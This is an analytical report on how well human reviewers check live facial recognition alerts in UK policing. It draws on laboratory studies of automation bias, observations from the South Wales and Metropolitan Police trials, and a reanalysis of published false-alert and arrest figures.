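In the experiment, 129 people recruited online in the United States judged 78 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. Everyone saw 26 pairs for 2 seconds, 26 for 5 and 26 for 10. After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were definite, fairly sure or guessing. They then saw the system's answer and gave a final one, without seeing the faces again. They could take as long as they liked over both answers.

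The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the system would be right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3% of the time. The real network had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers created the six errors by reversing its answers on pairs with scores near the threshold. Each viewing time included one pair showing different people that the system called the same person, and one pair showing the same person that it called different people.

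Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% before they saw the system's answer to 78.9% afterwards. The table breaks this down by viewing time. The figures for the first answer are calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues published.

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Relative fall in accuracy on the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 63% | 78% | 44% |
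| 5 seconds | 66% | 79% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 68% | 80% | 31% |

With the system's help, people who had seen the faces for 2 seconds did almost as well as those who had seen them for 10. This is weak evidence that people can judge a match quickly, because the improvement came from the machine. The participants still fell well short of the 92.3% that the system achieved alone.

On the 72 pairs that the system judged correctly, the average participant switched from a wrong answer to the right one about 12 times. On the six it got wrong, the average participant gave up a right answer about once. Gaining 12 right answers and losing one is excellent if the only aim is to make fewer mistakes. It is much less attractive for a safeguard, because the lost answer is on the kind of pair the safeguard exists to catch.

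By the end, the average participant had rejected about 12 of the system's 72 correct answers and fewer than two of its six wrong ones. Participants missed so many of the wrong answers partly because those six pairs were hard. The published figures imply that people judged somewhat fewer than half of them correctly before they saw the system's answer. Most of the errors they missed were therefore mistakes they had already made themselves, which the system's answer then confirmed.

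The percentages in the last column of the table are relative falls, so a drop from 50% to 28% counts as 44%. These percentages are close to the share of correct first answers that people abandoned when the system contradicted them, which averaged about 40% over the three viewing times. When the system correctly contradicted a wrong first answer, people changed their answer about half the time, so they were only slightly more willing to change their minds when the system was right than when it was wrong.

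How sure people felt mattered more. Those who had been guessing switched to the system's answer on 30% of the pairs it judged correctly and 33% of those it got wrong. Those who had been definite switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. Seeing the system's answers also made people more confident, raising the share of "definitely" answers from 34% to 44%.

### What the time experiment does to the argument

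Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time to look. The relative falls of 44%, 45% and 31% point that way, but the extra harm from time pressure was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). If viewing time had no such effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the effect. Each viewing time had only two pairs that the system got wrong, so a participant could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Only one of the two resembled a false alert. The researchers kept errors rare because a system that failed often would have been unrealistic.

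An earlier experiment by the same team had the same aim but used easier faces. Its results were also in the predicted direction, though not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The team suspected that participants had done so well alone that the system could add little, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. That explanation is reasonable, and the team registered both experiments in advance, but the predicted extra harm on error pairs did not reach significance in either experiment.

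The result supports the critics' claim that reviewers are not free to say no, because accuracy on the system's errors fell once people saw its answer, whether they had looked for 2 seconds or 10. It also gives some support to their claim about time. When first and final answers were taken together, people did significantly worse on the pairs the system got wrong if they had seen them more briefly, as experiments without machine help would suggest.

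Critics sometimes argue that haste makes officers defer to the machine's mistakes, which is plausible but unproven for faces. Hua and colleagues cite research on luggage screening in which people relied more on an automated aid under greater time pressure. Their own participants changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of pairs) than after 10 seconds (14.8%). But people given only 2 seconds make more mistakes to begin with, so an accurate system contradicts them more often, and they may change more answers without being any more deferential.

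A police force that arranged its deployments to give operators 10 seconds instead of 2 could expect somewhat better comparisons. But the software's answer would probably still influence operators, because people who had 10 seconds still abandoned nearly a third of their correct answers when the system's answer was different and wrong.

### A verdict compared with a numerical score

Fysh and Bindemann, Howard and colleagues, and Hua and colleagues all showed people a verdict of "same" or "different", so a police force can't use their results to decide whether to display the similarity score. Far fewer experiments have shown people a numerical score.

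In one of their five experiments, Carragher and Hancock added a score between 0 and 1 to the machine's verdict and found no further benefit. But participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the score could have changed how sure they were without changing the recorded answer.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, allowed for this by using a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". They used 160 pairs of men's faces, chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, and made mismatches rare by showing different people in only 16 pairs. They cite Papesh and Goldinger's finding that people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10% of pairs, compared with a quarter when they made up 50%.

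Participants judged each pair of faces first without help and then with the output of a real system. One group of 54 people saw its similarity score, adjusted so that the threshold was 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system judged all 160 pairs correctly, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Even so, nobody in either group got every pair right.

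The two groups were equally good at telling "same" pairs from "different" ones, and the system's output improved both by about the same amount. But those who saw only verdicts were more inclined to answer "match". This bias developed within the first 40 pairs and appeared even in the answers they gave before seeing the system's verdict on a pair, perhaps because they had come to expect a match after seeing so many.

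People who saw the score became much more confident in a match when the score was well above 0.5, but their confidence barely changed when it was close to 0.5. People who saw only verdicts changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the score was near the system's threshold or far from it, so they were too confident on the pairs where the system's result was least certain. Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score.

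The evidence for that recommendation has two weaknesses. The system made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch a false match. The verdicts also may not have caused the lean towards "match". In another experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs with no machine output, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the verdict group. The score may have reduced a tendency that people develop anyway when most pairs match.

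Confidence scores can also mislead people comparing faces. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates that software had supposedly found. This simulated a retrospective search, not a live alert. In one task, the researchers gave each candidate a confidence score at random, and participants rated the face with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator.

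In the other task, each candidate came with random background information. People most often misidentified the candidate whose information suggested guilt. An LFR alert may show why the person on the watchlist is wanted, which could have a similar effect. The operator needs that information to judge how urgent or risky an approach is, but it doesn't help them decide whether two faces match.

Both findings about scores could apply in the same live deployment. In the Corsight test, most of the false alerts scored within five points of the threshold, and an operator who understood the scale might have been more suspicious of those. The rest scored higher, and seeing the score could have made those wrong matches more convincing.

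If a force doesn't want the similarity score to influence an officer's decision, hiding it is safer than telling the officer to ignore it. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* that police officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages such systems provide. The researchers expected people to find this difficult, because people often process a conspicuous number before they can decide to ignore it. Fysh and Bindemann's students had the same difficulty ignoring labels.

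### How the tasks differ from a live alert

An LFR operator who hesitates may lose the person in the crowd, and that pressure could make accepting the match feel like the safer choice. Participants in these experiments did not face that risk. Howard and colleagues set no time limit, and Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking at the faces. The operator has an advantage in that the images can stay on the screen, whereas Hua and colleagues' participants could not look again at a face after the system had contradicted them. An engagement officer may also see the person directly, from several angles.

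In the studies by Mueller and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, people gave their own answer before they saw the system's. A police operator sees the software's answer along with the faces and has no earlier judgement to defend. Someone who has already answered "different" may find it easier to stand by that answer, so these two studies could understate the effect of an alert.

Participants in the experiments described here all worked alone, whereas an operator usually has colleagues in the van or on the radio. A colleague could point out a mismatch the operator missed. But if colleagues have already started moving towards the person, the operator may be reluctant to call them back.

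Participants in these tests faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who understand the consequences of missing a mismatch might be less inclined to answer "match", and call for a study of police officers and border staff. With LFR, consequences could bias an officer in either direction, since the officer may fear stopping an innocent person or being the one who let a violent offender pass.

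The participants were mainly students and members of the public, and none of these studies tested working LFR operators. Professionals might do better, particularly those selected and trained to compare faces, but daily use of the software does not guarantee it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, the earlier study of stored passport photographs, officers who checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day were no better at the task than students.

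Hua and colleagues' participants judged 78 pairs in about 20 minutes, and none of these experiments included the long waits an operator may have between alerts.

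## Researchers' observations of operators in police trials

Participants in those experiments did not have to decide before a passer-by walked away. Academics watched police operators work under that pressure between 2017 and 2019, when South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police were trialling LFR. Software and procedures have changed since, so the results do not measure how well operators review alerts today. But the studies appear to be the most detailed published accounts of what operators do when an alert arrives.

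### Three studies of two forces

The earliest study is *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018), by Davies, Innes and Dawson of Cardiff University. The researchers watched seven deployments for 35 hours in total, moving between vans and fixed camera sites. They also analysed the software's records and the operators' logbooks, and 31 operators answered a questionnaire after the first big event. Some operators were police officers and others were civilian staff. Two usually worked at each site, and they could send out engagement officers if any were free. NEC, the supplier, trained the first 38 operators in sessions of about three hours. Later recruits had only brief instructions from a colleague.

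Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) covers the last six of ten trial deployments, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey spent more than 50 hours observing, mainly in the control room (a van from Soho onwards), where intelligence officers assessed the alerts. He also attended briefings and debriefings. For each alert, he noted what the officers decided and what happened next, and he checked the facts with the police's own evaluators.

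Funding for the Cardiff evaluation came through South Wales Police, because the Home Office had made an independent evaluation a condition of its grant. A research council funded the Essex study. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the Metropolitan Police chose not to reply to a draft of the Essex study but attacked its findings after publication.

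Fussey, Davies and Innes then compared the two teams' observations in a joint paper, *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*. The paper includes no new deployments, but the teams had finished most of their fieldwork before they compared results, so neither was looking for what the other had found.

### Operators who rejected almost everything

South Wales Police first used LFR on a large scale around the Champions League football final in Cardiff in 2017. Over four days the system raised 2,632 alerts, and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%. Many watchlist photographs were poor, and the threshold of 0.55, which NEC had recommended, let through many weak matches. Operators became bored and frustrated, but they did not automatically approve the matches the software proposed.

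The 3% figure can't be used to check the operators' accuracy, because Davies and colleagues counted an alert as a "true positive" if the operators judged it correct. The logbooks were also incomplete, so the outcome is unknown for 654 of the 2,710 alerts that the force's first algorithm produced over three events.

The force then raised the threshold, used better photographs and installed a new algorithm. At three rugby internationals in early 2018, operators accepted 22 of 48 alerts, or 46%. Better software probably explains much of the increase, but operators who had come to trust the system might also have accepted weaker resemblances. Nobody independently identified all the passers-by, so the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

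The Cardiff researchers also reported that when an alert sounded, operators looked at the two images straight away, sometimes opened a wider view of the scene, decided whether they matched, and then looked out of the van for the person. Operators said they compared the eyes, nose, mouth, jawline and hairline. In some vans one person made most of the decisions, and civilian staff often left them to a police officer, so having a second operator did not always mean that two people judged the match.

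Some false alerts were easy to reject. At a boxing match in October 2017, the system matched one woman's old watchlist photograph to nine different people, both men and women. Other problems, such as delay, made the operator's decision useless. During the Champions League deployment, a researcher saw an alert arrive 90 seconds after the camera had filmed the face, by which time someone walking at an ordinary pace would have been about 125 metres away.

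### What happened to 42 alerts in London

The London trials produced far fewer alerts, 46 in all, and ran at one site at a time, so Fussey could follow each alert from the screen to the street. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before engagement officers were in place and one repeat alert for a person officers had already stopped.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts assessed | 42 |
| Judged not credible, no stop attempted | 16 |
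| Judged credible, stop attempted | 26 |
| Person lost, usually in a crowd | 4 |
| Person stopped and identity checked | 22 |
| Match confirmed right | 8 |
| Match confirmed wrong | 14 |

News reports used these numbers to claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, as in Davies (2019), *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, on ABC News. The 81% is the 34 alerts out of 42 that police did not confirm as right. Police confirmed only 14 of those as wrong. Nobody identified the other 20 people, who either walked on after officers rejected the match or disappeared before officers reached them.

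The same gap affects any estimate of how many false alerts the reviewers caught. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong and the four people who got away are excluded, officers rejected 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53%. If the alerts for those four people were also false, the share falls to 16 of 34, or 47%. If the four are excluded but two of the 16 rejected matches were right, the share is 14 of 28, or 50%.

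On the assumption most favourable to the reviewers, they caught about half of the incorrect matches. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers, who had clean photographs and no time limit, rejected about four in five. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different faces, but it gives no reason to assume that police officers in the field do better than ordinary people in a laboratory.

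If the 16 rejected matches were wrong, the review raised accuracy from about 21% of the alerts with a known outcome to 36% of the stops that followed. Even so, officers stopped the wrong person more often than the right one.

Officers also caught a larger share of false alerts later in the trials, which the average does not show. They accepted each of the first seven alerts, including all five in Stratford, and six of the seven were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, when the watchlist image showed a much older woman. From then on, under the same favourable assumption, they caught 16 of 24 false alerts, or two-thirds. Fussey and Murray saw operators grow more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. Different places, watchlists and equipment may also have contributed.

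Some of the later rejections needed little skill. In two cases the software had matched people of different sexes, and in a third it had matched people of different ethnicities. The reviewers may therefore have done worse than two-thirds on close lookalikes.

### Setting off before the decision

Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to act on an alert unless there was a reason not to. This presumption came from how the teams worked and contradicted their briefings, in which officers were told that an alert alone never established who someone was.

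Operators sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while they were still comparing the faces. They wanted the officers to keep the person in sight while they took time to decide. But the officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was wrong.

When operators in London disagreed about an alert, they resolved it by intervening. This became an explicit policy at the second Romford deployment. According to Fussey and colleagues, disagreements in South Wales did not always lead to intervention, so using the software does not inevitably create a presumption in favour of intervening.

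The handheld devices at Romford strengthened the tendency to act on matches. They showed engagement officers each alert at the same moment the operators in the van saw it, along with other possible matches that scored below the threshold. The police intended this as an extra check, because an officer on the street can compare the photograph with the person. But officers with the devices never rejected a match that the operators had accepted, and they frequently acted on matches the operators had rejected.

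Adding a second reviewer makes wrongful stops more common if that reviewer can accept matches the first rejected but can't overrule the first's acceptances. Suppose that two officers each reject two-thirds of false alerts, independently of each other. With one officer alone, 33 in 100 false alerts lead to a stop. That falls to 11 if both officers must accept a match before anyone acts, and rises to 56 if either can accept it.

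At the second Romford deployment, officers with handheld devices made the decision to stop someone at least five times. Two of those stops led to the arrest of wanted people and three were mistakes. In one of the mistaken stops, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform about 20 metres from the van, roughly 14 seconds' walk, and led him by the wrists into a side street. The operators in the van decided that the match was not credible, but officers had already stopped him.

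Fussey and Murray write that operators in the van had discarded all three wrong matches, although their table suggests that in one case the operators were too busy with the previous alert. If the operators had rejected all three and officers had waited for that decision, the review would have caught 19 of the 30 assumed false alerts, or 63%.

Waiting would also have risked losing correct matches. At Romford, reviewers in the van had rejected one of the two correct matches, and that person was arrested only because officers on the street went ahead anyway. In Soho, one officer left the van at once to follow a man while his colleagues were starting to conclude that the age difference ruled out a match. The man was the wanted person. In two of the eight confirmed matches, then, the more deliberate reviewers made the wrong decision or were moving towards it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that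 all 16 unchecked rejections were right.

Computer Weekly calls the presumption in favour of intervening a form of automation bias. That fits some of the behaviour, but officers who agree to intervene whenever they are split over a match may think that missing a wanted person is worse than stopping the wrong one. Training them to be sceptical of software would not change that judgement, but a rule against making a stop when officers disagree would keep them from acting on it.

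### Seconds lost to radios and crowds

In Stratford, engagement officers stood directly under the cameras or a few metres behind them. Anyone who triggered an alert passed them within seconds, so the operators had almost no time to compare the faces. Moving the officers further away gave operators more time but made it easier to lose the person. Fussey and Murray argued that police should favour the arrangement that allows proper review, even if they miss more people.

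Faulty equipment further reduced the time available to operators. During the first Soho deployment, an operator tried to radio a description of a man the system had flagged, found that neither the radio nor the tablets worked, and ran after the man himself. He had decided almost instantly. When officers later took time to compare the images, they saw that the man on the watchlist had moles on his face, the man in the street had none, and their eyes were different colours. The operator could have rejected the match from the information on the screen if he had had time to use it.

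This is better evidence that haste causes errors than laboratory studies can provide, because the officer had a real reason to hurry, but it is only one case. Fussey and Murray list the time of each alert but not how long each review took, so readers can't tell from their data whether slower decisions were generally more accurate.

Alerts also came at irregular intervals. At the second Romford deployment, three arrived within four minutes, and the team was still dealing with the first when the second came in. The second Stratford deployment produced one alert in 10 hours. It matched a woman to a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences, and the bored control room staff became busy. Officers lost her in the shopping centre, found her again with its security cameras and discovered she was the wrong person.

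### Scores read aloud

NEC's trainers wrongly told the Welsh operators that the similarity score indicated the probability that two images showed the same person. They also told operators to use their own judgement, not the score, when deciding whether to intervene. Operators nevertheless often read scores aloud, particularly high ones. Fussey and colleagues report that in several London cases a high score swayed the decision towards stopping someone.

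Davies and colleagues found that operators tended to accept more matches as the score rose, and that this link seemed to grow stronger as the system improved. Pairs with high scores usually look more alike, so operators would probably accept more of them even without seeing the score. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the score influenced anyone. The observers' accounts of officers discussing the score are stronger evidence of influence.

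Were the officers wrong to be impressed? Fussey and Murray list the scores of the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford that they analysed, and these can be compared with the outcomes:

| Score | Confirmed right | Confirmed wrong | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.60 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 or below | 2 | 9 | 19 |

A score above 0.60 suggested a correct match in these deployments, but two wrong matches scored exactly 0.60. One led to a wrongful stop, and the other was the match between people of different ethnicities. Two correct matches scored only 0.56, including the one that operators in the van rejected at Romford. An officer who relied on the score alone would have accepted some wrong matches and rejected some correct ones, and nobody had given the operators a table like this to show what counted as a high score.

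### Suspicion before anyone looks

Fussey and colleagues argue that an alert primes officers to be suspicious before they compare the faces, and that the watchlist adds to the effect because it presents everyone on it as worth stopping.

The South Wales system colour-coded watchlist entries by type, and operators grew concerned when they could not find someone whose colour indicated danger. Some also considered the alleged offence when judging a match. In London, an officer at one briefing called the technology "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. At the deployment that followed, officers accepted all four alerts they could act on, and all four were wrong.

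Observation can show that these influences were present when officers decided but, with no comparison group, it can't show what the same officers would have decided without them. The experiments with and without labels are better evidence on that question.

Operators did not all respond in the same way. One in Cardiff came to trust the system less after he had a run of bad alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. Officers who knew that an academic was noting each decision might also have looked more carefully than usual, or been keener to show that the technology worked. Fussey and colleagues record that many London officers already believed in it and saw their task as proving its worth to outsiders.

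### How the review has changed since

The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.55 throughout the observed trials and now use 0.64. At 0.64, the system would have flagged only three of the people in the table above. All three matches were correct, but police would have missed the other five people they correctly identified. The force's newer software may score the same faces differently, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the threshold matters.

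False alerts have also become rarer, falling from at least a third of alerts in the London trials to about 2% in 2024, so the low-prevalence effect is a greater concern now than it was during the trials.

South Wales Police redesigned their logbooks for LFR after the Cardiff researchers found gaps in them. The force brought the cameras back in April 2023, after the Court of Appeal's ruling and further trials. According to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023), the force said an independent evaluation had found no bias or discrimination in the way it used them. That finding does not show whether its officers compare faces well.

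National guidance from the College of Policing now gives the main decision to the engagement officer. In the London trials the control room was supposed to make it, and officers on the street departed from the plan when they overruled the control room. The change could make the engagement officer's second look a real safeguard. But if engagement officers still never reject a match the operator passes to them, as at Romford, the guidance could make that pattern official.

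No independent study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have observed British operators closely enough to show whether they can judge a match in seconds. Journalists have watched deployments, but they have not followed a series of alerts and recorded the operator's decision on each. According to Computer Weekly, Fussey, Murray and Stevens asked Parliament in 2021 for "robust monitoring" of how often users depart from the recommendations of tools like live facial recognition.

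Repeating the London study would now be much harder because false alerts are reported far less often. Fussey saw up to 34 in six deployments, while the Metropolitan Police reported 10 in the year to September 2025. A researcher who attended every deployment that year would have seen only those 10, unless the force had deliberately added others.

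## What police figures show about rejected and false alerts

Police records cover far more deployments than any researcher could attend. They could settle much of the argument about human review if forces published what reviewers decided on each alert and how often those decisions were right. But forces usually announce only the number of faces scanned, arrests made and false alerts.

### Totals for each force

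The newest full set of London figures is in the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a press release about the force's annual report. For Essex, Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) covers the first 38 deployments. The totals since April 2026 come from an announcement by Corsight, the supplier, which has an interest in good results. Biometric Update also gives the figures for Hampshire and Suffolk. Its *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* covers Greater Manchester, and its *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* covers a Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead.

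Two rows rely on weaker sources. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, repeats figures from Western Australia Police. The British Transport Police results come from a brief news item, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026).

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | People approached | False alerts | Arrests |
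|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | – | – | 10 | 962 |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | – | 1 | – |
| Essex, 22 deployments from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 143 | 0 | 57 |
| Greater Manchester, to August 2026 | over 1 million | – | – | 1 | – |
| South Wales, "several years" to 2025 | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, one year to October 2026 | 406,001 | – | – | – | 26 |
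| Suffolk, August 2026 | 82,590 | – | – | – | 4 |
| British Transport Police, London trial, 2026 | over 500,000 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Home Office, Holyhead, November 2025 | about 7,500 | – | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Western Australia, 2026 trial | over 905,000 | 209 | – | 8 | – |

A dash marks a missing figure. The South Wales entry is a police statement that Computer Weekly quoted.

The Metropolitan Police had not published a 2026 edition of their report by early November, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. They have announced newer arrest totals, and UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* reports more than 3,000 arrests since 2024. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from LFR.

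Arrest figures are a poor measure of whether reviewers judged the faces correctly. Two of Suffolk's four arrests came during a deployment that produced no alerts, so the software cannot have prompted them. In Essex, officers arrested 57 of the people they approached after 143 alerts. The other approaches were not necessarily mistakes, because watchlists include people whom the police only want to check. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people the London system flagged were not wanted for arrest. This objection concerns whom the force puts on its watchlist, and a match with someone not wanted for arrest can still be correct.

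### Dividing by scans or by alerts

Western Australia Police reported eight incorrect alerts as 0.0009% of the faces scanned, or about one in 113,000. The same eight errors were 3.8% of the 209 alerts, or one in 26. The rate per face scanned is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the cameras, but an officer judging an alert needs the rate per alert, because the officer never sees the other 905,000 faces.

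Neither figure shows what share of the people officers approached were the wrong person. The eight false alerts could have led to anywhere from no mistaken stops, if reviewers rejected them all, to eight, if reviewers rejected none and officers reached everyone. The totals therefore don't show how well reviewers caught false alerts.

Which force looks more accurate can also depend on whether false alerts are measured against scans or against all alerts. Essex had one false alert in 383,356 scans in its first 38 deployments, close to the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one in 300,000. But that false alert was 1.6% of Essex's 61 alerts, while South West Londoner puts the Metropolitan Police rate at 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. A rate of 87.5% can only be a share of alerts. On that basis, an Essex alert was about three times as likely to be wrong as a Metropolitan Police one,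 though one error is far too few for a firm comparison.

If London's 10 to 12 false alerts were 0.56% of its total, London had roughly 1,800 to 2,100 alerts, or about one for every 1,500 faces. Essex had one for every 6,300. London's cameras evidently found people on the watchlist more often, which by itself makes each alert more likely to be right.

Greater Manchester had one error in more than a million scans. The person was a white woman at the Manchester Marathon, according to Biometric Update, which doesn't give the total number of alerts. Without that total, the share of alerts that were wrong can't be calculated. British Transport Police had one false alert and no arrests in more than half a million scans, which would mean 98% of alerts were correct if the system raised 50, but none were if it raised only one.

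A report of no errors needs the same caution. If 1% of Essex's alerts were false on average, the force would have a roughly one in six chance of seeing none among 173. The Holyhead trial had only two interventions, with a watchlist of up to 4,868 people and a threshold of 0.64. Going by the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the same supplier's software, 7,500 faces would produce less than one false alert even at the looser threshold of 0.6. The trial was too small to test the software's false alert rate and much too small to test the reviewers.

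### False alerts caught before an approach

To judge how well reviewers catch false alerts, we would need to know the share they reject before anyone approaches the person. Suppose that one force has 100 false alerts and its reviewers reject 90, while another has 10 and its reviewers reject none. Both forces wrongly approach 10 people, so a count of mistaken stops would not show that the first force's reviewers caught 90% of its false alerts and the second's caught none.

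The Metropolitan Police come closest to publishing the share of false alerts that reviewers reject. Of the 10 people the system wrongly flagged, officers did not stop four, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If reviewers rejected all four of those matches, they caught 40% of the false alerts. But the press release gives no reason why the four were not stopped, and officers may have lost some of them in the crowd. Even if reviewers did reject all four, 10 cases are so few that their long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That range includes the roughly half of false alerts that officers caught in the London trials, but not the four in five that untrained volunteers rejected in the laboratory.

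The counts themselves vary:

| Source | False alerts | Not followed by a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| High Court judgment, January to 10 October 2025 | 12 | 4 |
| Biometric Update, early 2026 | 8 | 4 |

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives the eight, alongside a similar total of about three million passers-by. In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police themselves gave 12 for "last year". The High Court's period lies almost entirely within the one the force reported on, so either at least two false alerts occurred in the few weeks before 10 October or someone counted differently. Because the total is so small, a difference of two lowers the best possible catch rate from 40% to 33%.

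The figures depend on how a force defines a false alert. Under the College of Policing's definition, an alert is false as soon as an operator dismisses it. If the Metropolitan Police follow that rule, their reviewers dismissed at most four of roughly 2,000 alerts in a year, plus any dismissed matches that officers pursued anyway. Very accurate software could explain so few rejections, but so could reviewers who accept almost everything because almost every alert is correct. If the force instead leaves some dismissed alerts out of its count, its reviewers may have rejected many more, but the true number of false alerts would also be higher than the 10 it counted.

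### The 30 Essex alerts without an intervention

Essex's 173 alerts led to 143 interventions, which leaves 30 unexplained. Operators may have rejected some of these matches, or officers may have been busy with someone else or lost sight of the person. The system may also have flagged the same person twice, in which case one intervention would have dealt with two alerts.

The published totals would be the same whether the 30 alerts were false or correct. If all 30 were false and reviewers rejected every one, then 17% of all alerts were wrong, the software was much less accurate than the announcement suggests, and the human check worked perfectly. If all 30 were correct and each concerned a different person, the software made no mistakes, the reviewers had no errors to catch, and 30 people whom the police were looking for walked on.

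Essex Police publish more detail than most forces. Their record of each deployment lists incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions separately. Subtracting the second from the first would give the number of false alerts that did not end in a stop. That is close to the missing figure, though it would still include people who got away.

The entries for two deployments suggest a problem with how the force fills in the record:

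| | First deployment | Second deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 11 | 8 |
| Alerts counted as positive | 11 | 8 |
| Positive interventions | 9 | 5 |

The force counted all 19 alerts as positive but intervened correctly on only 14. For the other five, an officer may have recognised the person, or the alert may have repeated an earlier one. If neither happened, the force counted a match as correct without anyone confirming who the person was.

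Essex and Kent's joint policy, published by Kent Police, describes adjudication almost exactly as the College does. If Essex also uses the College's definition of a false alert, its count of zero means that operators dismissed no alerts in 22 deployments. If operators did dismiss some of the 30 alerts, the claim of no false matches covers only the people officers stopped.

Essex Police's equality impact assessment, *LFR EIA* (2026), lists an internal review of a deployment after a false alert on 19 October 2024. Such a review can establish what the operator saw and decided, which alert totals cannot, but it starts only once a force has recognised the mistake.

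### Why the tests predict more errors than Essex reports

The National Physical Laboratory's rate of one false alert in 5,700 passes implies about 62 in Essex's 353,000 scans. Watchlist length explains most of the gap between 62 and zero. The laboratory measured that rate with a watchlist of 18,000 images. With 1,800 images, it found one false alert in 57,000 passes, according to Biometric Update. The watchlist for one Essex deployment had 2,305 people.

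| Images on the watchlist | False alert rate | False alerts expected in 353,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 62 |
| 2,305 | about 1 in 45,000 | 8 |
| 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 6 |

The middle row is calculated on the assumption that the rate rises in proportion to the list's length and that every Essex deployment used a list of that length. Readers can check the assumption about length against the force's deployment records.

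Eight errors were expected and none were reported, which is still a large difference. If the true average were eight, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 3,000. But the laboratory's rate is only a rough estimate. If the true rate is half as high, the chance is about one in 50, so luck may explain part of the result.

A higher threshold would explain more. At 60 instead of 55, the laboratory's results imply about two false alerts for a list of 2,305, and a one-in-ten chance of none. Essex gives its threshold as 55, so this explanation works only if operators used a different setting on the day. The system's logs would show whether they did, and could also show whether the software counts people twice when they pass two cameras or turn back. If the 353,000 scans represent far fewer separate passes, the expected number of errors falls too.

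Accuracy is harder to check in street conditions. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a University of Cambridge test of the Essex system, in which 188 actors walked past police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. Incorrect identifications were extremely rare.

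Both results may occur because small or badly lit images lower everyone's similarity scores, so fewer people on the watchlist and fewer strangers reach the threshold. The false alert count would then be low because the system produces few alerts of any kind. The Cambridge team did its research between January and June 2025, and Essex later worked with the supplier to update the software. Repeating the test would show whether the new version recognises more people on the watchlist in the street.

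An operator cannot correct a missed match, because no alert appears on the screen. If all 173 alerts were correct and the system caught only half of the people on the list who walked past, about 170 others went by without an alert. At the laboratory's rate, the number would be about 20.

The remaining explanation is the way Essex records its alerts. The 30 alerts that did not lead to an intervention could easily include eight false ones. If operators rejected those eight and the force did not count them as false, the field results would agree with the laboratory's test, and the reviewers would deserve credit they do not get. This is the easiest explanation to check, because Essex would only have to publish why each of the 30 alerts ended without an intervention.

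### Who the false alerts fall on

Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved Black people, the BBC reported. At least four of the six people officers spoke to must therefore have been Black. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of 10 is statistically significant depends on what share of the people at risk of a false alert were Black. If half were, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, it would happen about four times in 10,000. The right share to use is not obvious, because a false match depends on who is on the watchlist as well as who walks past. The force may be right that 10 cases are too few to prove bias in the software, but they are also too few to rule it out.

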